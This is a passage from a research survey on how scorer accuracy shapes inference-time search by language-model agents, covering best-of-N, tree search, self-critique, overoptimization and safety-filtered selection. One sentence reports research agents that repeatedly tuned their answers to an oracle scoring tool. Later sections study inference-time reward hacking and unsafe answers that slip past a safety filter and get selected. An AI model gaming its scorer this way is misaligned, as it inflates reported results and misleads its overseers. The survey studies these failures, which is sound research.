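Researchers can test how accurate a scorer must be for search to help by changing only the scorer and keeping the generator and tasks the same. Some of these experiments include an oracle scorer, which reports task success without error, to show how well the agent could do with a perfect scorer.

### Inverting correct scores at random

Chen and colleagues controlled the scorer's accuracy directly. Their generator was CodeLlama-13B, an open model for writing code. It wrote SQL database queries for 400 questions from the Spider benchmark and 300 from the harder Bird benchmark, and short Python programs for 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

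For mathematics, the oracle gave a program a score of 1 if its answer matched the reference and 0 if not. For SQL, the score was the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the first five rows of the query's result and those of the reference query's result. Each time the software computed a score s, it returned s with probability τ and the inverted score 1 − s otherwise. At τ = 0.9, it inverted about one score in ten.

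The researchers compared three ways of using these scores:

- Best-of-N chose among five programs.
- Iterative correction also started with five programs, but then asked the generator to revise the best one. It ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early if the score passed 0.99 or failed to improve three times in a row.
- Tree search built a program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time, rating each step by the best of several completions.

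Best-of-five improved steadily as τ rose. On the SQL tasks, all the methods needed a τ of about 0.8 to beat greedy generation, in which the model writes one program and always picks the most probable token. Iterative correction was mostly no better than best-of-five until τ reached 1. Tree search did worse than both when τ was 0.8 or lower, but improved sharply at 0.9 and overtook them. The paper concludes that iterative correction and tree search need a scorer that is at least 90% accurate to improve much on best-of-N.

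Tree search keeps the best of several scores, which probably explains much of this pattern. Suppose it completes a step five times and every completion is wrong. At τ = 0.8, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five scores flips from 0 to 1. At 0.9 the chance is 41%, and at 1 it is zero. Best-of-five scores each program only once, so false high scores have fewer chances to occur.

With perfect scores (τ = 1), the share of correct answers was as follows.

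| Method | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy generation | 62.3% | 16.0% | 39.4% |
| Best of five | 71.0% | 27.0% | 64.1% |
| Iterative correction | 76.0% | 32.7% | 66.0% |
| Tree search | 76.2% | 29.3% | 73.0% (100 problems only) |

With a perfect scorer, the accuracy of best-of-five equals its coverage. On Spider, all five programs were wrong for 29% of the questions, so no scorer could have picked a correct one. Tree search generated correct programs for some of these questions, but its accuracy was only five points higher than that of best-of-five. The differences from best-of-five were statistically significant for both tree search and iterative correction on Spider, only for iterative correction on Bird, and for neither method on GSM8K.

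Tree search was also at least 10–20 times slower, mainly because it had to complete many partial programs. On Bird, with CodeLlama-13B as the scorer, tree search took 296 seconds per question, against 17 for best-of-five. A best-of-N agent could have sampled many more than five programs in that time, so the experiment doesn't show which method works better with equal computation.

Even a perfectly accurate oracle scorer did not always guide tree search well. On Bird, iterative correction answered 25 questions that tree search did not. In 12 of them, tree search had a correct partial program available but chose another with the same score. This could happen early in the search, because the oracle evaluated only finished programs and every step scored 0 until a completion succeeded.

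### Real scorers in the same experiment

Chen and colleagues then measured real scorers by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a correct program scores higher than a wrong one for the same problem. Each scorer was a language model, and its score was the probability it assigned to "Yes".

The scores were poor at first. In 25 of 50 sampled Bird pairs that CodeLlama-13B had ranked wrongly, it had preferred a query that would not run. The researchers therefore gave a score of 0 to every program that failed to run, and showed the scorer the output of the others. The second number in each table cell is the accuracy after this change.

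| Scorer | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% → 83.6% | 49.4% → 79.6% | 62.2% → 70.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 69.7% → 88.5% | 62.1% → 85.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% → 90.0% | 64.3% → 89.2% | 72.1% → 76.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

Without execution feedback, all three search methods did worse than greedy generation on Spider, whichever scorer they used. When feedback was added, best-of-five with the fine-tuned scorer answered 70.3% of the questions correctly, close to the 71.0% achieved with a perfect scorer.

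The sharp gain that the simulation showed at the 90% accuracy threshold did not appear in these results. GPT-3.5-Turbo with execution feedback was 90.0% accurate as a scorer on Spider, yet tree search with this scorer answered 66.0% of the questions and best-of-five answered 67.0%. On Bird, where the scorer was 89.2% accurate, tree search answered 22.7% and best-of-five answered 22.3%. GPT-4-Turbo exceeded 90% accuracy on GSM8K, but the researchers left it out of the search experiments because of its cost.

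The discrepancy arises partly because the researchers measured accuracy on programs from the best-of-five runs, whereas the other methods generated different programs. They examined 37 Spider questions that best-of-five answered correctly and iterative correction got wrong when both used the fine-tuned scorer with execution feedback. Scoring errors caused 29 of these failures. In 15, iterative correction had found a correct query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

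Random inversion also differs from the errors a real scorer makes. It is equally likely to affect any program, and rescoring the program would probably correct it, whereas a real scorer tends to repeat its mistakes on similar programs. On GSM8K, when asked to fix a program, CodeLlama-13B often copied it and added an explanation in English. The explanation shared words with the problem, which raised the score, but it stopped the program from running. Iterative correction with CodeLlama-13B as its own scorer solved only 10.2% of the problems, compared with 39.4% for greedy generation. Scoring programs that failed to run as 0 and showing the scorer the output of the rest raised this to 42.2%.

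The simulation could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well tree search works with a real scorer. If a scorer's mistakes all fall on a few problems, tree search can work well on the rest even when average accuracy is below 90%. A scorer with 95% accuracy can still fail if it overrates a kind of program that the search readily produces.

### Web agents with the true reward

Koh and colleagues replaced their web agent's scorer on 200 tasks from VisualWebArena, a version of WebArena whose tasks require interpreting images. The generator was always GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the search examined up to 20 states before committing to a course of action.

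| Scorer | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgement | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-34B, average of 20 judgements | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 judgements | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 judgements | 37.0% |
| True reward from the benchmark | 43.5% |

Averaging 20 judgements achieved about two thirds of the gain available from the true reward, compared with a fifth for a single judgement. LLaVA, an open model, saw only the current screenshot, so its lower result reflects less information as well as a different model. The subset was somewhat easier than the full benchmark of 910 tasks, on which search with 20 judgements raised success from 18.9% to 26.4%. The subset has only 200 tasks, and the last two rows differ by 13 of them.

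The agent still failed on 56.5% of the tasks with the true reward. The generator and the limits on the search probably caused these failures, since the true reward cannot mistake a wrong result for a right one. The agent considered at most five alternatives at each state and could take only five actions, although the hardest tasks typically take a person ten or more. However, more actions alone helped little. On the full benchmark, the same agent without search completed 19.8% of tasks when it could take 30 actions.

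The true reward gives 0 to every state short of success, so it cannot guide the agent towards a promising page. The same problem misled tree search on Bird. A scorer that rewarded progress as well as success might do better than 43.5%.

Tree search beat best-of-N in Koh and colleagues' experiments, unlike in Chen and colleagues'. With the same 20-judgement scorer, the success rate from choosing among complete attempts levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Tree search reached 32.0% while examining at most five states, which took roughly as much compute as five complete attempts. Koh and colleagues did not measure the scorer's pairwise accuracy, but the scorer was clearly imperfect, since replacing it with the true reward improved the results.

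### Self-critique and sound validators

Planning problems with formal rules let researchers compare a language model's verdict on a plan with the correct one. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems, which require rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4 wrote a plan for each problem, then judged it under a separate prompt. If it rejected the plan, it was given the criticism and tried again, up to 15 times.

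GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single attempt and 55 with self-critique. When VAL, a plan validator, replaced GPT-4 as the judge, the system solved 88. GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 wrong plans that the self-critique system returned, a false positive rate of 84%. That rate overstates how often GPT-4 would approve an arbitrary wrong plan, because the loop stops at the first approval and so mostly returns approved plans.

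*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a false-approval rate of 18.6% on a larger set of Blocksworld plans. Even this rate is high for a judge that decides when to stop. If the generator produced a wrong plan in every one of 15 rounds and the verdicts were independent, the judge would have a 95% chance of approving at least one of them.

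Their study added three more tasks, each with 100 problems. Graph colouring assigns colours to the points of a network so that connected points differ, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the names in the Blocksworld rules. The sound checker in the table is a program that always gives the right verdict. It described the first error to the generator, except in the "15 samples" column, where it picked out a correct answer from independent attempts.

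| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound checker, first error described | Sound checker, 15 samples | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

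Self-critique lowered success on three of the four tasks. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 mainly erred by rejecting correct answers, which the system then replaced with later, worse ones. This problem is hard to see from overall accuracy, because GPT-4 correctly judged 79.6% of the Mystery Blocksworld plans, while a judge that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from many attempts and a sound checker, and that detailed criticism adds little. The table supports this for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. But in Blocksworld, describing the error raised success to 87%, compared with 68% for 15 independent samples.

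One objection is that GPT-4 was a weak judge by later standards. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. The last column shows the share of the sound validator's gain that self-critique achieved.

| Problems | No critique | Self-critique | Sound validator | Share of the gain |
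|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Package deliveries | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Package deliveries, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Grid navigation, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

Taking the majority of five verdicts raised the first result to 89.3%. The earlier finding that self-critique generally fails at planning therefore no longer holds, though the gap tends to be larger on harder problems. False approvals were still the most common error, and the gain on the hard navigation problems was within the margin of error.

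Accuracy depended on the prompt as well as the model. On a validation set of Blocksworld problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro's initial accuracy was about 56%. Asking it to check the plan by reasoning step by step raised this to 57.5%, and asking it to verify each action gave 64.0%. Spelling out the procedure (look up the action's conditions, check them, write down the new state) gave 74.4%, and supplying the formal rules gave 79.5%. Vague prompts may therefore have caused some of the earlier failures. The best prompt requires exact rules to check against, which a shopping site doesn't provide.

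*How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (2025) also reports success without a sound checker. Its search method, using GPT-4o-mini, solved 90% of its Game of 24 problems after the researchers removed the program that checked answers. The method differs from the self-critique loop, so the gap between this result and GPT-4's 3% can't be attributed to better judging alone.

### Oracle comparisons with newer agents

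Recent coding studies seldom control the scorer's accuracy, but several compare a real selector with an oracle. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) sampled eight patches per issue in SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. A single attempt resolved 67.0% of the issues, and at least one of the eight patches was correct for 79.0%. Their selector, which discards suspect patches and then compares the rest in pairs, resolved 76.4%, achieving 78% of the gain over a single attempt that a perfect scorer would have given.

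They also held a set of patches from Qwen3.6-27B constant and gave the selector more information about the repository. Its pairwise accuracy rose from about 54% to 59%, and the share of the possible gain it obtained from 24% to 40%. A judge only slightly better than chance can therefore be useful for choosing among finished candidates. In theory, a majority vote over about 49 independent comparisons would raise accuracy from 59% to 90%. But repeated calls to one model share many mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

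*SWE-World* (2026) compared three trained scorers on the same attempts by a coding agent. The agent resolved 55.0% of issues with a single attempt. With eight attempts to choose from, the paper's own scorer raised this to 68.2%, almost nine points above the two earlier scorers, which reached 59.4% and 59.6%.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same pairwise measure as Chen and colleagues on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The scorer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked 73–78% of pairs correctly, depending on how the score was computed. That is close to GPT-4-Turbo's 76% on SQL, although command-line agent runs are much longer than database queries. Conventional whole-number ratings tied on 27% of pairs. Kwok, Li and colleagues reduced the ties by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

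*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gave research agents a tool that scored their submissions against the true test labels. The pooled score rose from 0.822 to 0.923 for agents using Qwen-122B and from 0.865 to 0.889 for those using Step-3.7-Flash. In some runs, the agents repeatedly adjusted their answers to suit the tool. Excluding these runs barely changed the result for Qwen-122B but lowered Step-3.7-Flash's score to 0.878, removing almost half of its gain. An oracle comparison can therefore overstate the value of accurate feedback if the agent can query the oracle freely.

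### Whether 90% is a general threshold

Selection among finished plans has no such threshold. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) proves a lower limit on how much a scorer gains over a random choice:

gain ≥ α × (average value of the best plan − average value of all plans),

where α is the probability that the scorer picks the best plan. If the best plan is worth 0.7 on average and all plans average 0.4, a scorer that finds the best one half the time gains at least 0.15. Any α above zero helps, provided that the scorer's wrong choices are no worse on average than random ones and that it doesn't fail mainly where there is most to gain. A scorer that systematically prefers the white kettle can break the first of these conditions.

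The 90% figure concerns only when tree search does better than best-of-five. It comes from a single 2024 study that used one generator, one implementation of tree search and randomly inverted scores. Even in that study, a real scorer with 90.0% accuracy did not produce the predicted advantage. On a different kind of task, Koh and colleagues' tree search beat best-of-N with an imperfect scorer. The threshold therefore applies only to its original setup. None of the 2026 studies repeats the inversion experiment with a current generator, so they don't establish a replacement figure for tree search.

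Tree search can also add little when the generator is strong. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) uses Lean, a programming language whose software checks proofs mechanically, as a sound scorer. GPT-5.4 completed 95.0% of 423 verification tasks by revising its work in a simple loop. The paper uses tree search mainly for smaller models, and because the loop is expensive.

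High accuracy can still matter a lot when an agent uses scores to allocate its budget. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) tested a program that allocates work based on the probability that a proof attempt will succeed, adding random noise to the true probability. With perfect estimates, the program cut costs by 62.0% compared with a fixed number of steps. The saving fell to 32.4% at a noise level of 4% and to 28.2% at 5%. The paper's notation doesn't make clear whether these levels are standard deviations or variances. If they are variances, a level of 4% means typical errors of about 20 percentage points, and the method is much less sensitive to noise than the levels suggest.

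## Experiments that increase search against a fixed scorer

When the scorer stays the same, extra search can keep raising the success rate, stop raising it, or lower it. Koh and colleagues' web agent kept improving as its tree search examined more states, but choosing among complete attempts soon stopped helping. The clearest declines come from single-answer tasks, such as mathematics problems, in which the model writes one response and no environment reacts to it. Researchers can compare hundreds or thousands of candidates on such tasks, whereas the agent experiments described so far used about 20 at most.

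### Weak tests and the value of another attempt

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied a simple form of search in which a model writes programs until one passes a set of tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Each benchmark's original tests served as the scorer, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also cut off everything after the decimal point, and it passed the original tests because their lists contained only whole numbers.

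With unlimited attempts, success on a task approaches the share of passing programs that are correct. For many of the weaker models, this limit was lower than GPT-4o's success rate with a single attempt, so they could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of attempts. Weaker models generally had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. This pattern came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

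Success levelled off in these experiments but did not fall. The value of searching can fall, though, if wrong programs do damage. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to each correct program and 0 to a task on which no program passed, and they subtracted a penalty for each wrong program the system submitted. They subtracted nothing for computation. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in their main comparison. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to attempt the tasks at all.

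An appendix to the paper explains these low numbers with a model of easy and hard tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, 58% of the tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Each attempt has an 87% chance of being correct on an easy task and a 13% chance on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows what these values imply for each further attempt after every earlier program has failed the tests.

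| Attempt | Tasks that get this far | Tests accept a correct program | Tests accept a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 15.2% | 21.2% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

Most easy tasks end at the first attempt, so the remaining tasks are mainly hard ones, on which a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt is worthwhile but a third is not. If it does twice as much harm, only the first attempt is worthwhile, and if it does more than about five times as much, no attempt is. If wrong programs do no harm, unlimited attempts raise success from 56% to 72%, but they also raise the share of tasks that end with a wrong program from 11% to 28%.

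The simplest remedy is therefore to limit the number of attempts. This saves computation, but the developer must estimate how much harm a mistake would do and the mix of easy and hard tasks. False positives increased sharply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, so those models could use many more attempts when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference between the models.

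People wrote the tests in these experiments, and the researchers assumed that the tests never rejected a correct program. Coding agents often have to rely on tests written by a model, which can reject correct programs as well as pass wrong ones. In the experiments, the wrong programs that passed followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than the correct ones, so weak tests may let through poor style along with bugs.

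### Beam search against plain sampling

Guiding search with a scorer can make the results worse. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with independent sampling on GSM8K and on 500 problems from the harder MATH benchmark, using two small open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, as generators. At each step of the beam search, the generator wrote eight continuations for every surviving partial solution, and the scorer determined which ones to keep. The scorer was either a value model, which predicts whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, or a process reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd data.

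The researchers compared coverage at equal numbers of finished solutions, so their results show whether any finished solution was correct, but not which answer a system would have submitted. Beam search could have lower coverage and still submit more correct answers if a larger share of its finished solutions were right.

Beam search was ahead of plain sampling when each method produced a single solution. On GSM8K, with the process reward model, it led by more than 20 percentage points. Plain sampling was ahead by the time each method had produced 16 solutions, and it led by about five points at 32. On MATH, plain sampling overtook beam search with the value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of solutions favours beam search, because it generates roughly eight times as much text for each finished solution. With equal computation,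 plain sampling would have overtaken it sooner.

The table shows the change in DeepSeekMath 7B's coverage, in percentage points, when beam search replaced plain sampling. Level 5 problems are the hardest. For the last two columns, the researchers left problems of that level out of the training data.

| Scorer and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 4, unfamiliar | Level 5, unfamiliar |
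|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 | +14.1 | +1.2 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −25.8 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +8.1 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −46.1 | −39.1 |

The largest losses were on the harder problems, even though guided search is meant to find solutions that random sampling would rarely reach. Unfamiliar problems increased the value model's losses by 6.5 and 8.9 points. They changed the results by only one or two points for the process reward model, which already did badly on familiar problems.

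To find where the searches failed, the researchers completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. They examined failed searches that used the value model and kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. In 77–89% of these failures, depending on the generator and problem set, the search generated valid partial solutions at some step and discarded all of them. In the rest, the generator produced no valid candidate at some step. The labels are imprecise because a flawed partial solution can reach the right answer by luck, and a good one can miss it in every trial completion.

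As the number of candidates for the first selection increased to 256, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the scorers' selections improved little or became worse. One probable reason is that the surviving solutions share mistakes. If the scorer overrates one approach to a problem, that approach can fill the whole beam, whereas independent samples still cover the alternatives.

Yu, Li and Wang tested two ways to rely less on the scorer when pruning. In the simpler one, the search chooses survivors by lottery. A candidate with score v has a chance of survival proportional to

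e^(v/T),

where T, the temperature, controls how much the score matters. The remedy needs no further model calls. The table shows how much more often a selection step kept at least one valid solution, in percentage points.

| Problems | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.6 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| MATH | +2.8 | +5.4 | +6.1 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +8.7 | +11.8 | +11.2 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +5.3 | +10.3 | +11.2 |

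If scores lie between 0 and 1, a temperature of 10 makes the best candidate at most 1.11 times as likely to be drawn as the worst. Choosing almost at random therefore kept valid solutions more often than following the value model's ranking did.

The alternative is to finish each partial solution once, rate the result with the same scorer, and use that rating for the selection. This raised the measure by 1.7 points on MATH and by 2.5 points on unfamiliar Level 5 problems, but required a complete solution for every candidate at every step. Giving equal weight to the old and new ratings lowered the measure by 0.8 points on MATH. The study measured both remedies only at the selection step, so it is unclear how many more problems they would solve.

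These results are compatible with the success of Koh and colleagues' tree search, which examined at most 20 states. Its advantage over complete attempts may be limited to small budgets, where beam search was also ahead here. Larger scorers might also move the crossover to a larger budget, but Yu, Li and Wang did not test this.

### The first overoptimization curves

More search can also lower success in absolute terms. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using single answers to written prompts. Having people rate thousands of answers per prompt would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then selected answers with a small model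 and checked the result with the large one, whose rating they called the gold score.

To put different values of N on one scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far selection shifts the distribution of answers away from the generator's own. For best-of-N,

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

With N = 16, this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. The square root of the KL divergence, written d, is then 1.35. The gain in the gold score followed the curve

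R = d(α − βd),

where α measures the initial benefit of selection and β measures how quickly overoptimization wears it away. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Both coefficients depend on the reward model. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| N | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
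| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The decline is slow because d grows only with the square root of the logarithm of N. In this example, the gain would return to zero at about 24 million candidates. An experiment with a few dozen candidates might show no decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it with up to 60,000. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. More training data led to better gold scores and less overoptimization, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator benefited less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

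Independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce such a peak, so the reward models must have made errors of another kind. The gold score also comes from a model, so errors the gold model shares with a reward model do not appear in these curves. The gold score measures preference, which can differ from task success.

### Finding the peak

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) observed the same pattern in *From Curiosity to Caution*, using problems whose answers are either right or wrong. In their best-of-N test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and an open reward model chose one. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512, with most of the 512 answers added after the peak.

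Using the best N instead of 512 would have gained almost eight points and saved computation. However, Yu, Wu and Block identified the best N from accuracy on the test problems. A developer would have to choose N using other problems with known answers, and the best N might differ on new problems.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses examples with both a score and a true reward to look for the setting at which the average true reward is highest. The paper uses "reward hacking" for what this report calls overoptimization.

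Their approach relies on a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. This leaves four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or steady decline. The theorem is named "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows steady improvement.

The theorem also needs a stronger condition than the paper states. Suppose we rank a generator's possible answers by score. The lowest 90% are correct, the next 9.9% are wrong, the next 0.099% are correct, and the top 0.001% are wrong. Best-of-N then succeeds 90% of the time with one candidate, 9% with 100, 90% with 10,000 and almost never with a million, so the success rate changes direction more than once. The result holds for best-of-N if the chance of being correct changes direction at most once as the score increases. Otherwise, a pilot with a few candidates can miss a higher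 peak that needs more candidates.

### Selecting less sharply

Another remedy keeps N fixed and weakens the preference for the top score. In soft best-of-N, the system draws one of the N candidates at random, and candidate i has probability

P(i) = e^(λrᵢ) / (e^(λr₁) + … + e^(λr_N)),

where r is the score. At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the kettle task, the scores were 0.8 for plan A, 0.9 for plan B and 0.6 for plan C. With λ = 10, the agent would choose A 26% of the time, B 70.5% and C 3.5%. It would sometimes avoid the white kettle, whereas best-of-N never would. But if A had scored 0.9 and B 0.8, soft selection would have lowered the agent's success from 100% to 70.5%.

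The extra computation is negligible, but the developer must choose two settings, N and λ. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a method with one setting, best-of-Poisson. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and uses the result as N. For a given average score, this method shifts the distribution of answers almost as little as is theoretically possible. It can still overoptimize, so μ needs tuning just as N does.

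Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, developed a related algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, which limits how far the distribution of selected answers can move from the generator's usual distribution. According to Yu, Wu and Block (who also co-wrote the first paper with Huang), the method prevents performance from falling as N increases. But for most combinations of generator and reward model, it struggled to beat ordinary best-of-N with N set to its best value. They attribute this to excessive conservatism, since the limit treats all unusual answers alike, including good ones.

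### Penalising unfamiliar candidates

Yu, Wu and Block instead apply a separate penalty to each candidate. Their reasoning is that a reward model is accurate on ordinary answers, while a large search finds unusual ones whose scores it has never had to get right. The method has three stages:

1. The generator answers a set of training problems. The reward model processes these answers, and the researchers record its internal activations at one layer.
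2. A small network learns to predict those activations. It needs no information about which answers are correct.
3. During the search, the system measures the network's prediction error on each candidate and selects the highest value of score − λ × error.

The error is small on familiar kinds of answer and large on unusual ones. Suppose that, after rescaling, one answer has a score of 2.0 and an error of 2.5, and another has a score of 1.0 and an error of 0.5. With λ = 0.8, their adjusted scores are 0 and 0.6, so the second answer ranks higher. The penalty takes about as much computation as the original score.

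The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512. The researchers trained the small network only on GSM8K, so the other two problem sets test it on unfamiliar material.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
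| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

At N = 512, the penalty raised GSM8K accuracy by 9.6 points. The gain over the reward model alone at its best N was 3.3 points. The paper's 15.5% figure is a relative improvement that compares the highest accuracy with the penalty to the accuracy without it at N = 512. The paper also describes accuracy with the penalty as rising monotonically, although it fell by 1.5 points from its peak.

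On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the system did best when it chose the most familiar answer without using the reward model. The penalty may therefore have worked partly by favouring a familiar format. In an example from the paper, the reward model gave a very high score to a long, wrong answer that lacked the requested final line. The penalty moved that answer to 996th place out of 1,000.

The method worked less well when the small network predicted the activations of a randomly initialised network, as in an earlier technique from reinforcement learning, with accuracy of at most 74.9% at N = 512. Larger prediction networks reproduced the activations more accurately but also did slightly worse, because their errors were smaller on unusual answers too.

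These results all come from single-answer tasks. Penalising unfamiliar plans is a particular risk for an agent, because a difficult task may require a plan unlike any the generator usually proposes.

### Choosing among answers that pass a safety filter

Many systems use one model to reject unsafe answers and another to rank the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) examines how the errors of the two models combine. The filter lets some unsafe answers through, and the ranking model can then favour them. If 1% of the generator's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the system selects one of them 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% of the time with 500.

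In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts that ask for harmful content. Llama Guard, an open safety model, filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked the ones that passed. A separate classifier from the HarmBench project labeled each selected answer as safe or unsafe. The share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256.

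With the same answers and filter but a different reward model, Skywork, the share of unsafe selections fell to 6.8%. An unsafe answer is selected when no safe answer passes the filter or when it outranks all the safe ones that do. At N = 256, no safe answer passed the filter in 1.6% of selections with either reward model. Unsafe answers outranked safe ones in 11.7% of selections with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. More search can therefore reduce safety or improve it, depending on how the reward model ranks unsafe answers that pass the filter.

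Wachi and colleagues tested a remedy similar in principle to that of Huang and colleagues. Each candidate that passes the filter receives a probability proportional to

max(0, score − t),

where the threshold t depends on the candidates' scores and on a setting, β, that controls how evenly the method spreads its choices. If all three kettle plans had passed a filter, a β of 0.1 would set t at 0.7. The agent would then choose plan A a third of the time, plan B two thirds of the time, and never plan C. After the method caps extreme scores, no single one can take nearly all the probability, so the chance of selecting an unsafe answer has an upper limit that does not depend on N.

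With Beaver, the remedy kept the rate of unsafe selections closer to the filter's original error rate. With Skywork, it produced more unsafe selections than ordinary best-of-N (8.7% compared with 6.8%), because it also weakened a ranking that favoured safe answers. The remedy adds little computation, but it cannot identify which of the accepted answers are unsafe.

The HarmBench classifier makes its own mistakes, and prompts asking for harmful content are not typical of ordinary use. The theory applies to a fixed set of independent candidates, which can be complete plans. It does not cover beam search, tree search or agents that use each score to decide what to generate next. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such agents might amplify the filter's errors even more, but have not tested this.

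### Choosing a robot's next movement

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that acts repeatedly. Its vision-language-action model turned camera images and a written instruction into movements for a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the model sampled up to 75 short movement sequences. A physics simulator predicted the result of each, and a score combined predicted safety with progress on the task. The arm executed the highest-scoring sequence, and the model then sampled again.

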